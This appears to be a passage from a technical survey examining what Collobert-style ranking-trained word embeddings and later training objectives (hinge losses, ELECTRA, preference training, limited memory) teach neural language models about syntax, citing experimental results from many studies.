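After training their language models by ranking, Collobert and colleagues kept only the lookup table, which holds 50 numbers for each word. As evidence of what the table contained, they published lists of neighbouring words and the scores of tagging programs initialised with it. Other researchers have tested the same embeddings or similar ones.

### Neighbours before and after

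Two words are neighbours if their embeddings are close together as points in 50-dimensional space. Collobert and colleagues listed the ten nearest neighbours of six words, first in a network they had trained only to label semantic roles, and then in their first ranking model. These are the first four neighbours of three of the words:

| Word | Role labelling only | After ranking |
|---|---|---|
| France | persuade, Faw, Blackstock, Giorgi | Austria, Belgium, Germany, Italy |
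| scratched | odd, Anchieta, emigration, marking | nailed, smashed, punched, popped |
| reddish | widescreen, Antica, shabby, awe | greenish, bluish, pinkish, purplish |

The neighbours in the middle column look random. The role labeller was trained on under a million words of annotated text, in which many dictionary words are rare. Each training step changes only the embeddings of the words in its example, which means many of the 100,000 embeddings can hardly have moved from their random starting values. The ranking model was trained on 631 million words.

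After training by ranking, all ten neighbours of "scratched" are verb forms ending in "-ed". The network received each word as a dictionary index, without its spelling, so it must have learned the similarity from the windows in which these words occur. "Smashed" fits in most of the windows where "scratched" does, so giving the two words similar embeddings helps the network score both correctly.

The same pressure can put opposites together. Chen, Perozzi and colleagues (2013), in *The Expressive Power of Word Embeddings*, point out that "bad" can replace "good" as easily as "excellent" can, so both end up close to "good". They tested the embeddings released with the 2011 software by training simple classifiers on isolated words. The embeddings did best at telling singular nouns from plural ones. Agreement depends on this distinction, so the table contains one of the two facts a model needs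 to choose between "is" and "are". The model also needs to know which noun is the subject, which the table doesn't contain.

### The transfer test

The 2011 paper's main evidence comes from four tagging tasks: part-of-speech tagging, chunking, named-entity recognition and semantic role labelling. Chunking divides a sentence into short phrases that contain no other phrases. Named-entity recognition finds the names of people, places and organisations.

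The group trained the same network on the same annotated text, starting its lookup table with either random numbers or the embeddings from a language model. Training could then change these values. The results table below is for the larger language model and a sentence-level loss, which scores a whole sequence of tags, including how well each tag follows the one before. Part-of-speech scores are percentages of words tagged correctly. The others are F1 scores, which combine the share of the network's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds.

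| Task | Random start | With embeddings | Comparison system | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 96.37 | 97.20 | 97.24 | 95% |
| Chunking | 90.33 | 93.63 | 94.29 | 83% |
| Named entities | 81.47 | 88.67 | 89.31 | 92% |
| Semantic roles | 70.99 | 74.15 | 77.92 | 46% |

Role labelling depends most on sentence structure, and it is the only task where the embeddings closed less than half the gap. The comparison system for that task had six parse trees per sentence, so the gap partly reflects the value of those trees.

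But role labelling also comes last on a measure that ignores the comparison systems, the share of the error (the distance from a perfect 100) that the embeddings removed. That share was 39% for named entities, 34% for chunking, 23% for parts of speech and only 11% for semantic roles. Embeddings can be more useful when annotated text is scarce, but scarcity doesn't explain the difference between the last two tasks, which each had over 900,000 annotated words.

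The sentence-level loss, which also trains scores for which tag follows which, improved role labelling about five times as much as embeddings trained on 852 million words of text. With random starting word vectors and a loss that treated each tag separately, the role labeller scored 55.40. Adding the embeddings raised the score to 58.34, while switching to the sentence-level loss instead raised it to 70.99.

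The named-entity result is probably slightly inflated. Turian, Ratinov and Bengio (2010) point out in *Word representations* that the Reuters collection includes the text of the named-entity benchmark. The larger language model trained on much of that collection, so it had probably trained on some of the test sentences, though without their labels. The smaller model, which trained only on Wikipedia, reached 87.58 and closed 78% of the gap.

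### Adding parse trees

To test whether the embeddings could replace parse trees, Collobert and colleagues also gave the role labeller a tree. They took one tree per sentence from an existing parser and turned it into tags. At the lowest level, each tag gives the type of the smallest phrase containing the word and the word's place in that phrase. They then trimmed the lowest branches and tagged the words again, up to four times.

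This lowest level is finer than chunking. In "They are starting to buy growth stocks", chunking treats "are starting to buy" as a single verb phrase. The lowest level separates those four words because, in the tree, each begins a new verb phrase or clause inside the previous one.

| Input to the role labeller | F1 on the test data |
|---|---|
| Words only | 74.15 |
| Words and chunks | 74.72 |
| Words and lowest level, predicted by the group's own network | 75.49 |
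| Words and lowest level, from the parser | 75.65 |
| Words and five levels, from the parser | 76.06 |

The tree improved the score by 1.91 points, of which 1.50 came from the lowest level. That level marks where the smallest phrases begin and end, but not which larger phrases contain them. The four higher levels, which show the nesting, added only 0.41. The experiment doesn't show why. Role labelling may need little information about nesting, or the network may have been unable to use it well when each level was given as a separate list of tags.

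The group's own network predicted the lowest-level phrases slightly better than the parser did, with an F1 of 92.25 against 91.94. It was a tagging network like the others, so the lowest level of a parse tree seems to depend mostly on nearby words. However, the network learned these phrases from trees annotated by linguists.

The comparison with the six-tree system is also less discouraging when both systems use the same single tree. On the validation data, the group's network then did slightly better, scoring 75.42 with all five levels of the tree against 74.76 for the established system. Without a tree, the embeddings fell short of that system's one-tree score by about two and a half points, at 72.29.

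Even this may overstate what ranking had put in the embeddings, because training the role labeller also changed them. When the group kept the embeddings fixed in a further experiment, scores on the other three tasks rose or fell by less than one point. The role labeller with trees fell from 76.06 to 72.24, below its score with adjustable embeddings and no trees.

### How much of this is word classes?

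A much simpler method provides nearly the same benefit. Brown clustering, which dates from 1992, sorts words into classes so that the class of one word gives as much information as possible about the class of the next. It considers only pairs of adjacent words. Collobert and colleagues made 1,000 such classes from the same text and gave them to their networks in place of the embeddings:

| Task | Fixed embeddings | Brown clusters |
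|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.10 | 96.92 |
| Chunking | 94.45 | 94.35 |
| Named entities | 88.79 | 87.15 |
| Semantic roles | 72.24 | 72.09 |

The embeddings clearly outperformed Brown clusters only on named entities. On the three tasks that depend more on grammar, ranking 11-word windows gave almost no improvement over Brown clusters, which come from a two-word model. Since Brown clusters contain only word classes, this is strong evidence that the useful grammatical content of the embeddings was mainly word classes.

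Turian and colleagues got a similar result with their own version of the ranking model. They added its embeddings to existing systems for chunking and named entity recognition. In chunking, the F1 score rose from 93.79 to 94.10 with the ranking embeddings and to 94.11 with Brown clusters. In named entity recognition, it rose from 84.39 to about 87.9 with the embeddings and to 88.52 with the clusters. Embeddings from a model that predicted the next word scored 94.00 in chunking and 88.13 in named entity recognition, so the ranking criterion had no obvious advantage.

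Turian and colleagues' 0.31 gain in chunking is about a tenth of the gain in the 2011 paper. One likely reason is that their chunker already received part-of-speech tags, while the 2011 network received only words and capitalisation. If the embeddings mainly supply word classes, they should help much less when a system already has part-of-speech tags.

There are other possible reasons, because the two sets of embeddings were trained quite differently. Turian and colleagues used only 37 million words and five-word windows, and they replaced the last word instead of the middle one. Collobert and colleagues listed several of these differences when they noted that the copies performed worse than the originals.

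The small corpus also exposed a weakness in how training handled rare words. Turian and colleagues calculated that on each pass through the text, a rare word might appear in five real windows but serve as the false replacement about 138 times. In named-entity recognition, most errors involved rare words, and the clusters led to fewer of these errors than the embeddings did. In chunking, most errors were on common words, and the two did equally well.

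### Embeddings inside a parser

Tagging tests a model's knowledge of hierarchy only indirectly. Andreas and Klein (2014), in *How much do word embeddings encode about syntax?*, added the 2011 embeddings to a parser that builds phrase trees. They chose a parser without embeddings so that any improvement would have to come from the ones they added.

They tried three ways of using them. The first replaced a word the parser had never met with its nearest known neighbour, so that "hey" would behave like "hello". The second let words with similar embeddings share statistics, which could help with rare words such as first names. The third gave the parser the numbers themselves as features. The last method never beat the standard parser, so for the final test they combined the other two:

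| Training sentences with trees | Parser alone (F1) | With embeddings (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 72.02 | 72.43 |
| 3,000 | 84.09 | 84.36 |
| 39,832 | 90.70 | 90.11 |

The first two improvements were small but statistically significant. With the full training set, the embeddings made the parser slightly worse. They made no significant difference when the researchers tested the parser on a different kind of English text, or when they trained and tested it on French.

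Andreas and Klein conclude that the embeddings contain syntactic information, but that a parser can learn the same information from a small number of trees. For example, they found that "each" lies close to "every", and "few" close to "most". The parser they used was already known to benefit from such distinctions, and it learns them on its own by splitting broad word classes into narrower ones.

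Results for dependency parsers, which link individual words instead of building phrases, are more positive. In *Substitute Based SCODE Word Embeddings in Supervised NLP Tasks* (2014), every set of embeddings tested improved an English dependency parser. Andreas and Klein suggest that embeddings give dependency parsers a level of grammatical abstraction that phrase treebanks already provide through their labels. This hypothesis fits the idea that the embeddings contain word classes.

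*Deep Learning for Efficient Discriminative Parsing* (Collobert, 2011) presents a phrase-structure parser and reports that it was about as accurate as well-known parsers such as Collins's, and far faster. Its few input features included embeddings from the 2008 ranking model. The network predicts a tree one level at a time, using the levels it has already predicted. Embeddings trained by ranking can therefore serve as input to a good parser, but this parser learned from annotated trees how to build phrases.

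### One entry per word

The 2011 lookup table could not have contained the tree of a particular sentence, however well it was trained. *Learning to Embed Words in Context for Syntactic Tasks* (2017) distinguishes between a word type, which is an entry in the vocabulary, and a word token, which is one occurrence of that word in a text. The table has one embedding per type, but a word's place in a tree is a property of the token.

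In *What's in an Embedding?*, Köhn (2015) trained linear classifiers in seven languages to predict facts about a word in a sentence from its embedding alone. Some facts concerned the word itself, such as its part of speech or tense, while others concerned the sentence's syntax tree, such as the word's grammatical relation to its head, the word it depends on.

A classifier whose only input is the embedding of "keys" must predict the same label every time. If "keys" is a subject in 40% of its occurrences, an object in 35% and something else in the rest, the classifier can be right at most 40% of the time, by always predicting "subject". Köhn estimated this maximum accuracy across all the words in his data by giving each word its most common label.

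The better embeddings came close to the ceiling on every task. They predicted parts of speech very well, and a word's grammatical relation less well. Köhn didn't test the 2011 embeddings, but the ceiling applies to any table with one entry per word, whether its training used ranking or cross-entropy. A wider window doesn't raise the ceiling. With one of the word2vec methods, part-of-speech accuracy was 94.4% for both five-word and 11-word windows.

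*Parsing as Pretraining* (2020) represents a parse tree as a sequence of labels, one per word, and uses a single layer to predict the labels from the word vectors. If that layer handles each word separately and the vectors come from a fixed table, "dog" gets the same label in "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog", although it is the subject in the first and the object in the second. A network has to combine the vectors of several words to give "dog" different labels in the two sentences.

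Any knowledge of phrases in the 2011 language models would have been in the layers that combine words, which Collobert and colleagues didn't transfer. The modest gain in role labelling therefore isn't evidence that ranking failed to teach the models about phrases.

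## Experiments that change the training objective

Later researchers tested whole networks, including the layers that combine words. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that keep the network and the training text the same and change either the training objective or how much of the preceding text the network can use.

### A margin between two verb forms

Noji and Takamura (2020), in *An Analysis of the Utility of Explicit Negative Examples*, added a ranking loss to an ordinary language model. The model was an LSTM with about 40 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, and it learned to predict the next word from 80 million words of Wikipedia text. The researchers used software to find the present-tense verbs in this text and switch each one between singular and plural, so that "is" became "are". They also swapped reflexive pronouns such as "himself" and "themselves". For each of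 these words, they added the loss

max{0, 10 − log p(right form) + log p(wrong form)}

where both probabilities depend on the preceding words. This is the 2011 hinge with log probabilities as the scores and a margin of 10 instead of 1. It reaches zero only when the right form is about 22,000 times as probable as the wrong one.

The choice of wrong words is the biggest difference from the 2011 method. Random replacement very rarely compares "are" with "is", whereas this loss makes that kind of comparison at every present-tense verb.

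The test consisted of artificial minimal pairs, and a model was right if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. These are average percentages over five training runs:

| What comes between the two related words | Prediction only | With the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 92.6 | 98.6 |
| Subject relative ("The authors that like the chef laugh") | 91.5 | 99.8 |
| Long verb phrase ("The senators like to watch television shows and are…") | 82.2 | 99.0 |
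| Object relative ("The authors that the chef likes laugh") | 84.5 | 93.7 |
| Object relative without "that" | 75.7 | 89.4 |
| Object relative, with a reflexive pronoun instead of a verb | 74.9 | 73.9 |

Ordinary prediction hardly suffered. Perplexity, the number of equally likely words that would leave the model just as uncertain, rose from 49.5 to 50.4.

Noji and Takamura also tried a penalty that lowers the probability of the same wrong forms without comparing them with the right ones. With this penalty, the model scored 88.7% on agreement across object relatives and 95.2% across prepositional phrases, both lower than with ranking. An extra task of predicting whether the next verb is singular or plural helped much less, with scores of 86.3% and 92.7%. This is some evidence in favour of ranking, but the researchers chose the margin and the weights of the other losses based on scores on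 syntax tests, and different choices could have changed the gap.

To test whether the improvement generalized, they trained some models without any wrong forms of the 13 test verbs, and others without wrong forms in one construction, such as after a subject relative clause. Most of the improvement remained in both cases. The score for long verb phrases fell from 99.0% to about 90%, mostly because of the verb "like", which is usually a preposition in Wikipedia. The original model got only 13% of the pairs right when "like" was the second verb. On pairs without "like" or "likes", the models scored 99.2% with the test verbs withheld and 98.0% with the construction withheld, compared with 93.5% for the original model.

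The gain therefore came from more than memorised verb forms. It carried over less well to object relatives, where withholding the construction reduced accuracy more. It also didn't extend to a different kind of rule, which allows "No authors have ever been popular" but not "Most authors have ever been popular". The researchers had made no wrong examples for this rule, and accuracy on the simple cases fell from 99.2% to 97.7%.

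Object relatives stayed difficult even when Noji and Takamura added up to 680,000 more sentences containing them. The best average was 97.1%, below the 99.8% for subject relatives with the same vocabulary. The researchers suspect a limitation of the LSTM itself.

These results show that a hinge loss can strengthen agreement across phrases. They don't show that ranking alone would teach it, because the network was also learning by prediction and the researchers used their knowledge of English to decide which replacements were wrong. For two rules, the researchers in effect acted as Gold's informant, who tells the learner which sentences are ungrammatical.

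Changing the training data can also help, without negative examples. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) kept next-word prediction and trained GPT-2 Small, a transformer, on 100 million tokens of web text. The researchers picked nine types of minimal pair on which the model scored below 50%. When 1% of the training data was synthetic text aimed at the relevant construction, scores improved substantially on eight of the nine. Random synthetic text didn't have this effect.

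### Detecting replaced words

Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *ELECTRA*, trained transformers from scratch on corrupted text, with far more context than the 2011 model had. Training works as follows:

1. The program hides about 15% of the tokens in a passage of up to 512.
2. A small network, the generator, fills the gaps with plausible guesses. It learns by ordinary masked-word prediction.
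3. A larger network, the discriminator, reads the whole altered passage and estimates, for every token, the probability that it is the original. A correct guess by the generator counts as original.
4. After training, the researchers discard the generator and keep the discriminator.

ELECTRA's discriminator is trained by classification rather than ranking, because it judges each word as real or replaced without comparing it with an alternative. Clark and colleagues describe ELECTRA as related to word2vec's negative sampling but much larger in scale, and they cite the 2011 model as one that ranks real data above negative samples.

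Their formula for the ideal discriminator shows what it learns. Let p be a word's true probability in a context, g the probability that the generator gives it, and a the number of unhidden tokens per hidden one, which is about 5.7. The ideal output is

D = p(a + g) / (ap + g)

Suppose that "is" has a true probability of 0.01 in "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table". If the generator also gives it 0.01, then D is 0.85, because most instances of "is" in the discriminator's input there are real. But if "cabinet" leads the generator to give "is" a probability of 0.20, D falls to 0.23. The discriminator is therefore trained most on the generator's mistakes, so a small generator that makes agreement errors supplies hard examples of them.

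The formula can also be solved for p if the generator's probabilities are known, so an ideal discriminator contains the same information as masked-word prediction, much as the ideal logistic ranking scores do. In practice, ELECTRA was slightly worse than BERT, Google's masked-prediction model, at guessing hidden words (75.5% correct versus 77.9%).

To test grammar, Clark and colleagues used CoLA, a collection of sentences from linguistics publications labelled as acceptable or not. Before testing each model, they trained it further on about 8,500 labelled examples. Scores run from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect agreement with the labels. In the fairest comparison, between two models with 335 million parameters trained with the same data and amount of computation, ELECTRA scored 69.3 and BERT 67.0. With 110 million parameters, the gap was wider, with ELECTRA at 59.7 and BERT at 52.1. Clark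 and colleagues suggest that ELECTRA does well because spotting ungrammatical sentences resembles spotting fake words. Because both models received extra training on labelled examples, CoLA only indirectly tests what the original objective taught.

A further experiment separated the task from the number of words that count towards the loss. The scores are averages over GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks that includes CoLA:

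| Task | Tokens that count | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|
| Predict hidden words (BERT) | 15% | 82.2 |
| Predict the originals of replaced words | 15% | 82.4 |
| Detect replaced words | 15% | 82.4 |
| Predict the original of every word | All | 84.3 |
| Detect replaced words (ELECTRA) | All | 85.0 |

When the training loss included only 15% of the tokens, detecting replaced tokens and predicting masked ones scored the same. Most of ELECTRA's advantage came from learning from every token, which isn't specific to detection. The table has no separate score for grammar, so the choice of task could still affect it.

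*Pre-Training Transformers as Energy-Based Cloze Models* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020), from the same group, introduces Electric, a version that scores each word, as the 2011 model scored each window. The score is an "energy", which is low when the word fits its context, and the model learns by binary noise-contrastive estimation. With 110 million parameters, Electric averaged 84.1 on GLUE, between BERT's 82.2 and ELECTRA's 85.1. CoLA is only one of the eight tasks in this average.

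The researchers also added up Electric's word scores to choose among 100 candidate transcripts of recorded speech. With comparable training text, 5.18% of words were wrong in the transcripts Electric chose for clear recordings, compared with 5.64% for GPT-2. This is useful evidence that a network trained to reject replacements can rank sentences, but a transcript may score highest because of its vocabulary or meaning rather than its syntax.

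Tests of the finished models agree with the CoLA results. *Blackbird Language Matrices* (2026) cites the rankings on Holmes, a benchmark that uses probes to test linguistic knowledge. ELECTRA ranked 16th, ahead of the masked-prediction models DeBERTa (21st), BERT (41st) and RoBERTa (45th). Unlike the two 335-million-parameter models above, these four models differ in several ways besides the objective.

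### Small models in the BabyLM challenge

The BabyLM challenge makes such comparisons fairer by limiting the training text to 10 million or 100 million words in its main tracks (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). Many entrants report scores on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 English minimal pairs covering 12 areas of grammar.

The leading entries have used prediction. *Masked Diffusion Language Models with Frequency-Informed Training* (2025) describes the 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, as a combination of masked-word and next-word prediction. In 2025, the model from Edman and Fraser's *Mask and You Shall Receive* (2025) ranked first on language tasks in the 10-million-word track. It hides words more or less often depending on how well it predicts them. Work for the 2026 challenge includes *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), which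 uses next-word prediction, and *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026), which combines next-word and masked-word prediction. The best-known results therefore compare cross-entropy objectives with one another and give little basis for judging replaced-word detection on so little text.

The kind of prediction a model is trained to make does seem to matter. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) combines 134 BLiMP averages from published work. Models that read only from left to right scored 8.9 points lower than models that use the context on both sides of a word, after adjusting for the amount of training data. But these results come from many separate studies, and the two types of model calculate a sentence's score differently. *More Room for Language* (2024) warns that BLiMP results also depend heavily on temperature, a setting that makes a model's probabilities more or less extreme. It recommends finding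 the best temperature for each model before comparing different types.

### Predicting every word or only some

Losses can also differ in which words they cover. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on artificial sentences that fit two different rules. In "my zebra by the yak swims", for example, the verb agrees with both the subject and the most recent noun. They then tested the networks on sentences like "my zebra by the yaks swims", where a network scores 100% if it follows the hierarchical rule of agreement with the subject, and 0% if it follows the most recent noun.

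They used five tasks of this kind, including changing active sentences to passive and turning statements into questions. They compared five objectives:

| Objective | What the network predicts |
|---|---|
| Language modelling | Every word of the input and the answer, from the words before it |
| Prefix language modelling | Only the words of the answer |
| Sequence-to-sequence | Only the words of the answer, with separate parts for reading and writing |
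| Classification | One label, such as the correct verb |
| Cloze completion | Hidden words at a few chosen positions |

None of these objectives is a ranking loss. Most of the networks had 18 million parameters, and the training sets for four of the tasks had 100,000 examples each. The researchers ran each experiment with five seeds, which set the random starting values.

Nearly all the networks mastered the kinds of sentence they had trained on. Only language modelling gave consistently good results on new kinds, though its average was about 75% on two of the five tasks. Some runs reached 100% and others fell well short. Prefix language modelling did well on passives, and sequence-to-sequence training did well on changing past tense to present, but each did much worse on the other tasks.

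Changing the size of the networks didn't remove the difference on English questions. The next-best result came from a 12-layer prefix model, which averaged 60%, compared with 76% for language modelling. On German questions and passives, some prefix models did as well as language models. A recurrent network trained to form English questions also learned the hierarchical rule with language modelling but not with the sequence-to-sequence objective, so the effect isn't limited to transformers.

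Ahuja and colleagues explain this by simplicity. A network that only has to choose one verb can use a very short rule about the nearest noun. A network that has to predict every word needs a description of whole sentences, and phrases can make that description shorter. They tested the idea by writing grammars for the agreement task and calculating

log posterior = log prior + log likelihood

The prior is higher for grammars with fewer symbols and rules. The likelihood is higher for grammars that give the training data more probability. The best grammar has the highest total, which means the one closest to zero:

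| Grammar | Prior, 120 sentence types | Likelihood | Total | Total, 12 sentence types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Finite-state, nearest noun | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| List of every sentence type | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| Any word class after any other | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

A sentence type is a sequence of word classes, such as determiner, singular noun, verb. With 120 types, the phrase grammar is the best choice because it is much simpler than the finite-state grammar and fits almost as well. With 12 types, the data are so limited that the crudest grammar is best. Consistent with this, the transformers trained on 120 types chose the hierarchically correct verb almost every time, while those trained on 12 showed no preference between the two rules.

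The calculation quantifies Chomsky's argument that grammars without phrases become too complex. The results stayed the same when the researchers varied how strongly the calculation favored simple grammars. However, two datasets are weak evidence for a correlation, and the calculation compares grammars that the researchers wrote themselves, so it doesn't show that a transformer contains anything like them.

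For most of the training, networks learning to form questions contained both a part that followed the hierarchical rule and a part that followed the nearest-noun kind of rule. The researchers found these parts by switching off selected attention heads, the units that perform attention in each layer. Partway through training, one full network was right on 30% of the new sentences. With one selection of heads left on, it was right on all of them. With another, it was right on none, although it still handled the familiar types perfectly. When the researchers added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find a part of the network that followed the other rule.

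Like language modelling, the 2011 criterion has a loss that covers whole texts rather than a few chosen words, because every word of the corpus appears in the middle of a window. If coverage is what matters, ranking should encourage the hierarchical rule too. But the criterion uses the words on both sides of the middle word, and Ahuja and colleagues had less success with objectives of that kind. In early trials, hiding random words worked poorly even on familiar sentence types. Their results don't show how ranking would perform.

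### The direct comparison

None of these experiments trained a modern network from scratch on the 2011 ranking loss, with whole sentences as input, and then tested its syntax. ELECTRA was trained on corrupted text with a wide context, but not by ranking. Noji and Takamura added a ranking loss to a prediction objective.

The computation that ranking requires is one likely reason for preferring other methods. In 2011 ranking took relatively little computation because the network was tiny and the dictionary was large. For a transformer, running the network takes most of the computation. A next-word model makes 20 predictions in one run over a 20-word sentence. A ranking model would need 20 extra runs to compare each word with one replacement while leaving the rest of the sentence intact. ELECTRA and Electric avoid these extra runs by replacing many words at once, so the discriminator judges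 each word in a slightly corrupted context.

A direct comparison would train identical transformers on the same text with cross-entropy, the hinge loss and the logistic loss. It should include both random and plausible replacement words, since Noji and Takamura's results and the ELECTRA formula suggest that the choice of replacements matters a great deal. Ties should count as half right, the same as a guess, because Papusoi and Nisioi (2025) found that a BabyLM evaluation program could give full marks to a model that scored both sentences in a pair equally.

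### Limiting memory

The window is easier to test separately from the criterion, because researchers can restrict a transformer's access to earlier words and leave everything else alone. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, did this with next-word models of 13.7 million parameters, trained on 10 million or 100 million words from BabyLM. They multiplied the attention that each word pays to a token d places back by

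B(d) = 1 if d < E, and otherwise 1 − ((d − E + 1)/(n − E))^(1/(eα))

Here n is the length of the context, α controls how fast memory fades, and e is about 2.72. E is the size of a buffer of recent tokens that the model retains perfectly. Beyond the buffer, B falls with distance and reaches zero at the far end of the context.

Without a buffer, fading memory made prediction slightly worse, and the models made many spelling errors because their memory of the pieces of the current word was fading. With a buffer of 10 tokens, or about seven words, fading memory made prediction slightly better. BLiMP accuracy rose by 1.04 percentage points with 10 million words of training text and by 2.30 points with 100 million. The gains were clearest in areas such as subject–verb agreement, and no area became significantly worse.

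The two models in each comparison had the same starting values and were trained on the text in the same order, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the improvement in prediction. The improvement was still tiny, about as large as the usual variation between seeds. Thamma and Heilbron added the buffer after the version without it failed, but they chose it using only the smaller dataset and then found the same benefit on the larger one.

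They think fading memory helps because most grammatical links are short, and a small model with little data benefits from not having to learn this. They expect the benefit to be smaller when a model trains on as much text as large models use. A more ambitious explanation is that losing the exact words forces a model to store more abstract information, but their experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

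The experiment shows that a model can learn agreement while favoring nearby words, and that this preference can even help. The result doesn't solve the problem with the 11-word window, which cuts off distant words completely. Fading attention only reduces a distant subject's influence, and a transformer can also pass information along in steps, from one word to a nearer one in each layer.

Gradually loosening a model's memory limit during training may also help. Jeffrey Elman reported in 1993 that a small recurrent network learned an artificial grammar better when its memory started short and grew. Thamma and Heilbron report that Mita and colleagues found a similar benefit for transformers in 2025, mostly late in training, when the limits had become much looser.

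### Ranking whole answers

Ranking losses are now common in the later training of chat models. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same request, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. The standard pairwise loss is

log(1 + e^(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected))))

where r is the score of a whole answer. This is the logistic ranking loss, with two answers in place of a real window and a corrupted one. The chat model then learns to produce answers with high scores. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and defines r as

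r = β × log(p(answer) / p₀(answer))

Here p is the probability that the chat model gives the answer, p₀ is that probability before preference training, and β is a constant. When training starts, p equals p₀, so both answers have a score of zero. The loss changes only how probable an answer is relative to that starting point.

Chat models are trained on people's rankings of answers only after they have learned to write fluent English by predicting a vast amount of text. The model being trained usually wrote the answers, so both answers in a comparison tend to be grammatical, and people choose the one that is more helpful, accurate or polite. If "the keys are" appears in both answers, the comparison gives almost no information about agreement. The success of chat models therefore isn't evidence that ranking teaches syntax.

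Few studies directly measure the effect on grammar, and some of them test related kinds of later training. *QFrBLiMP* (2025) tested models on 1,761 minimal pairs in Quebec French. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, didn't reliably improve grammar and sometimes made it worse. Instruction tuning often includes more than preference training, so this result can't isolate the effect of the ranking loss. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) reports that adjusting models to match human reading times slightly lowered their BLiMP scores, even with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

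*Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (2026) provides a closer test. The researchers trained small models on child-scale amounts of text, then fine-tuned them with reward models, some of which imitated parents' feedback to children. None of the parental rewards reliably improved scores on BLiMP or on Zorro, a similar minimal-pair test with vocabulary from speech to children. Rewards based on communication, particularly on whether a listener would ask for clarification, made the models' own sentences somewhat more grammatical. A reward that targeted grammar directly improved both the minimal-pair scores and the models' own sentences.

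## Whether trained networks choose hierarchical rules over linear ones

Ahuja and colleagues used training sentences that fitted both a rule about phrases and a rule about word order. Tests like theirs help distinguish two claims that are easy to confuse: that a network can learn hierarchical syntax when the evidence for it is plain, and that a network is disposed to learn the rule about phrases even when a rule about word order fits the evidence just as well.

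### Moving an auxiliary

The standard example is the English yes/no question. "The zebra does chuckle" becomes "Does the zebra chuckle?" when the auxiliary, a helping verb such as "do", "can" or "has", moves to the front. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, compare two rules that describe this change:

- Move the main verb's auxiliary.
- Move the first auxiliary.

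The rules produce the same question for most sentences, but not for "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". The first rule gives "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" and the second gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" To find the main verb's auxiliary, a speaker has to treat "your zebras that don't dance" as one noun phrase and skip the auxiliary inside it.

Chomsky used this example to argue that people are born with a preference for rules about phrases, because children rarely hear a question that separates the two rules, yet they all settle on the first. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, and they still dispute how rarely children hear such questions.

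McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks to copy a statement or turn it into a question, depending on a marker at the end. The training questions never had a relative clause on the subject, so the hierarchical and linear rules both fitted all of them. Such clauses did appear in the statements the networks copied. Some questions had a relative clause at the end, which ruled out a third rule, "move the last auxiliary".

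The researchers then asked for questions like the one about the zebras and checked only the first word, because most networks made unrelated mistakes later in the sentence. A second task, changing past tense to present, pitted agreement with the subject against agreement with the most recent noun. The table gives the median percentage of hierarchical answers over 100 runs:

| Network | Questions | Tense |
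|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2 | 4 |
| GRU, a relative of the LSTM | 1 | 4 |
| GRU with one kind of attention | 78 | 0 |
| Ordered Neurons network | 5 | 5 |
| GRU, with brackets around phrases in the text | 35 | 0 |
| Tree network, correct trees | 99 | 94 |
| Tree network, trees that always branch to the right | 5 | 7 |

One task isn't enough to show whether a network has chosen a hierarchical rule. The GRU with attention looks hierarchical on questions, but on tense it always made the verb agree with the most recent noun. Another network's accuracy on questions ranged from 17% to 90% depending only on the random seed.

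Only the tree network with correct trees gave hierarchical answers on both tasks. It processes a sentence much as Bottou's merging network does, and generates its output by splitting phrases in the same way. The shape of the tree almost entirely determined which rule the network followed, whereas Bottou had found that it hardly mattered. However, the researchers supplied the correct trees for both the input and the output, which is far more help than a child or a language model gets.

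The ordinary networks could learn the hierarchical rule. When McCoy and colleagues added training questions that fitted only that rule, a GRU without trees put the right auxiliary first 100% of the time. It did equally well when they added questions that fitted only the first-auxiliary rule, and so did the tree network. The two designs differed in which rule they tended to learn, and clear evidence could override that tendency.

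The tense results call for some caution because, as Ahuja and colleagues point out, the first noun in this dataset is always the subject of the main verb. A network could therefore score perfectly with the rule "agree with the first noun", which doesn't depend on phrase structure.

### Very long training

Early experiments also found that transformers learned linear rules. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, argue that the earlier researchers stopped training too soon. Researchers usually end training when accuracy stops improving on held-out sentences of familiar types. Murty and colleagues continued for 300,000 steps and tested the model on unfamiliar types along the way.

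At the point where training usually stops, their best design averaged below 40% accuracy on questions and below 50% on tense. By the end of training, it averaged nearly 90% and nearly 80%, although accuracy on familiar sentences had levelled off long before. Machine learning researchers call such late improvement "grokking". Networks of medium depth did best, while those with very few or very many layers rarely or never reached 80%. The networks learned by ordinary next-word prediction and received no syntax trees.

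This overturns the conclusion that a network needs built-in trees to prefer the hierarchical rule. But the preference is fragile, since it depends on the number of layers and takes a very long time to appear. The usual measure of progress also does not predict it.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, a 2025 paper, trained 80 copies of each transformer on the question task and found that the results clustered at two separate levels, so an average of 75% may describe few actual networks. The paper also varied the training statements. Those with a clause in the middle encourage the hierarchical rule, while those with a clause at the end encourage the linear one, so the mix of sentences partly determines which rule a network follows.

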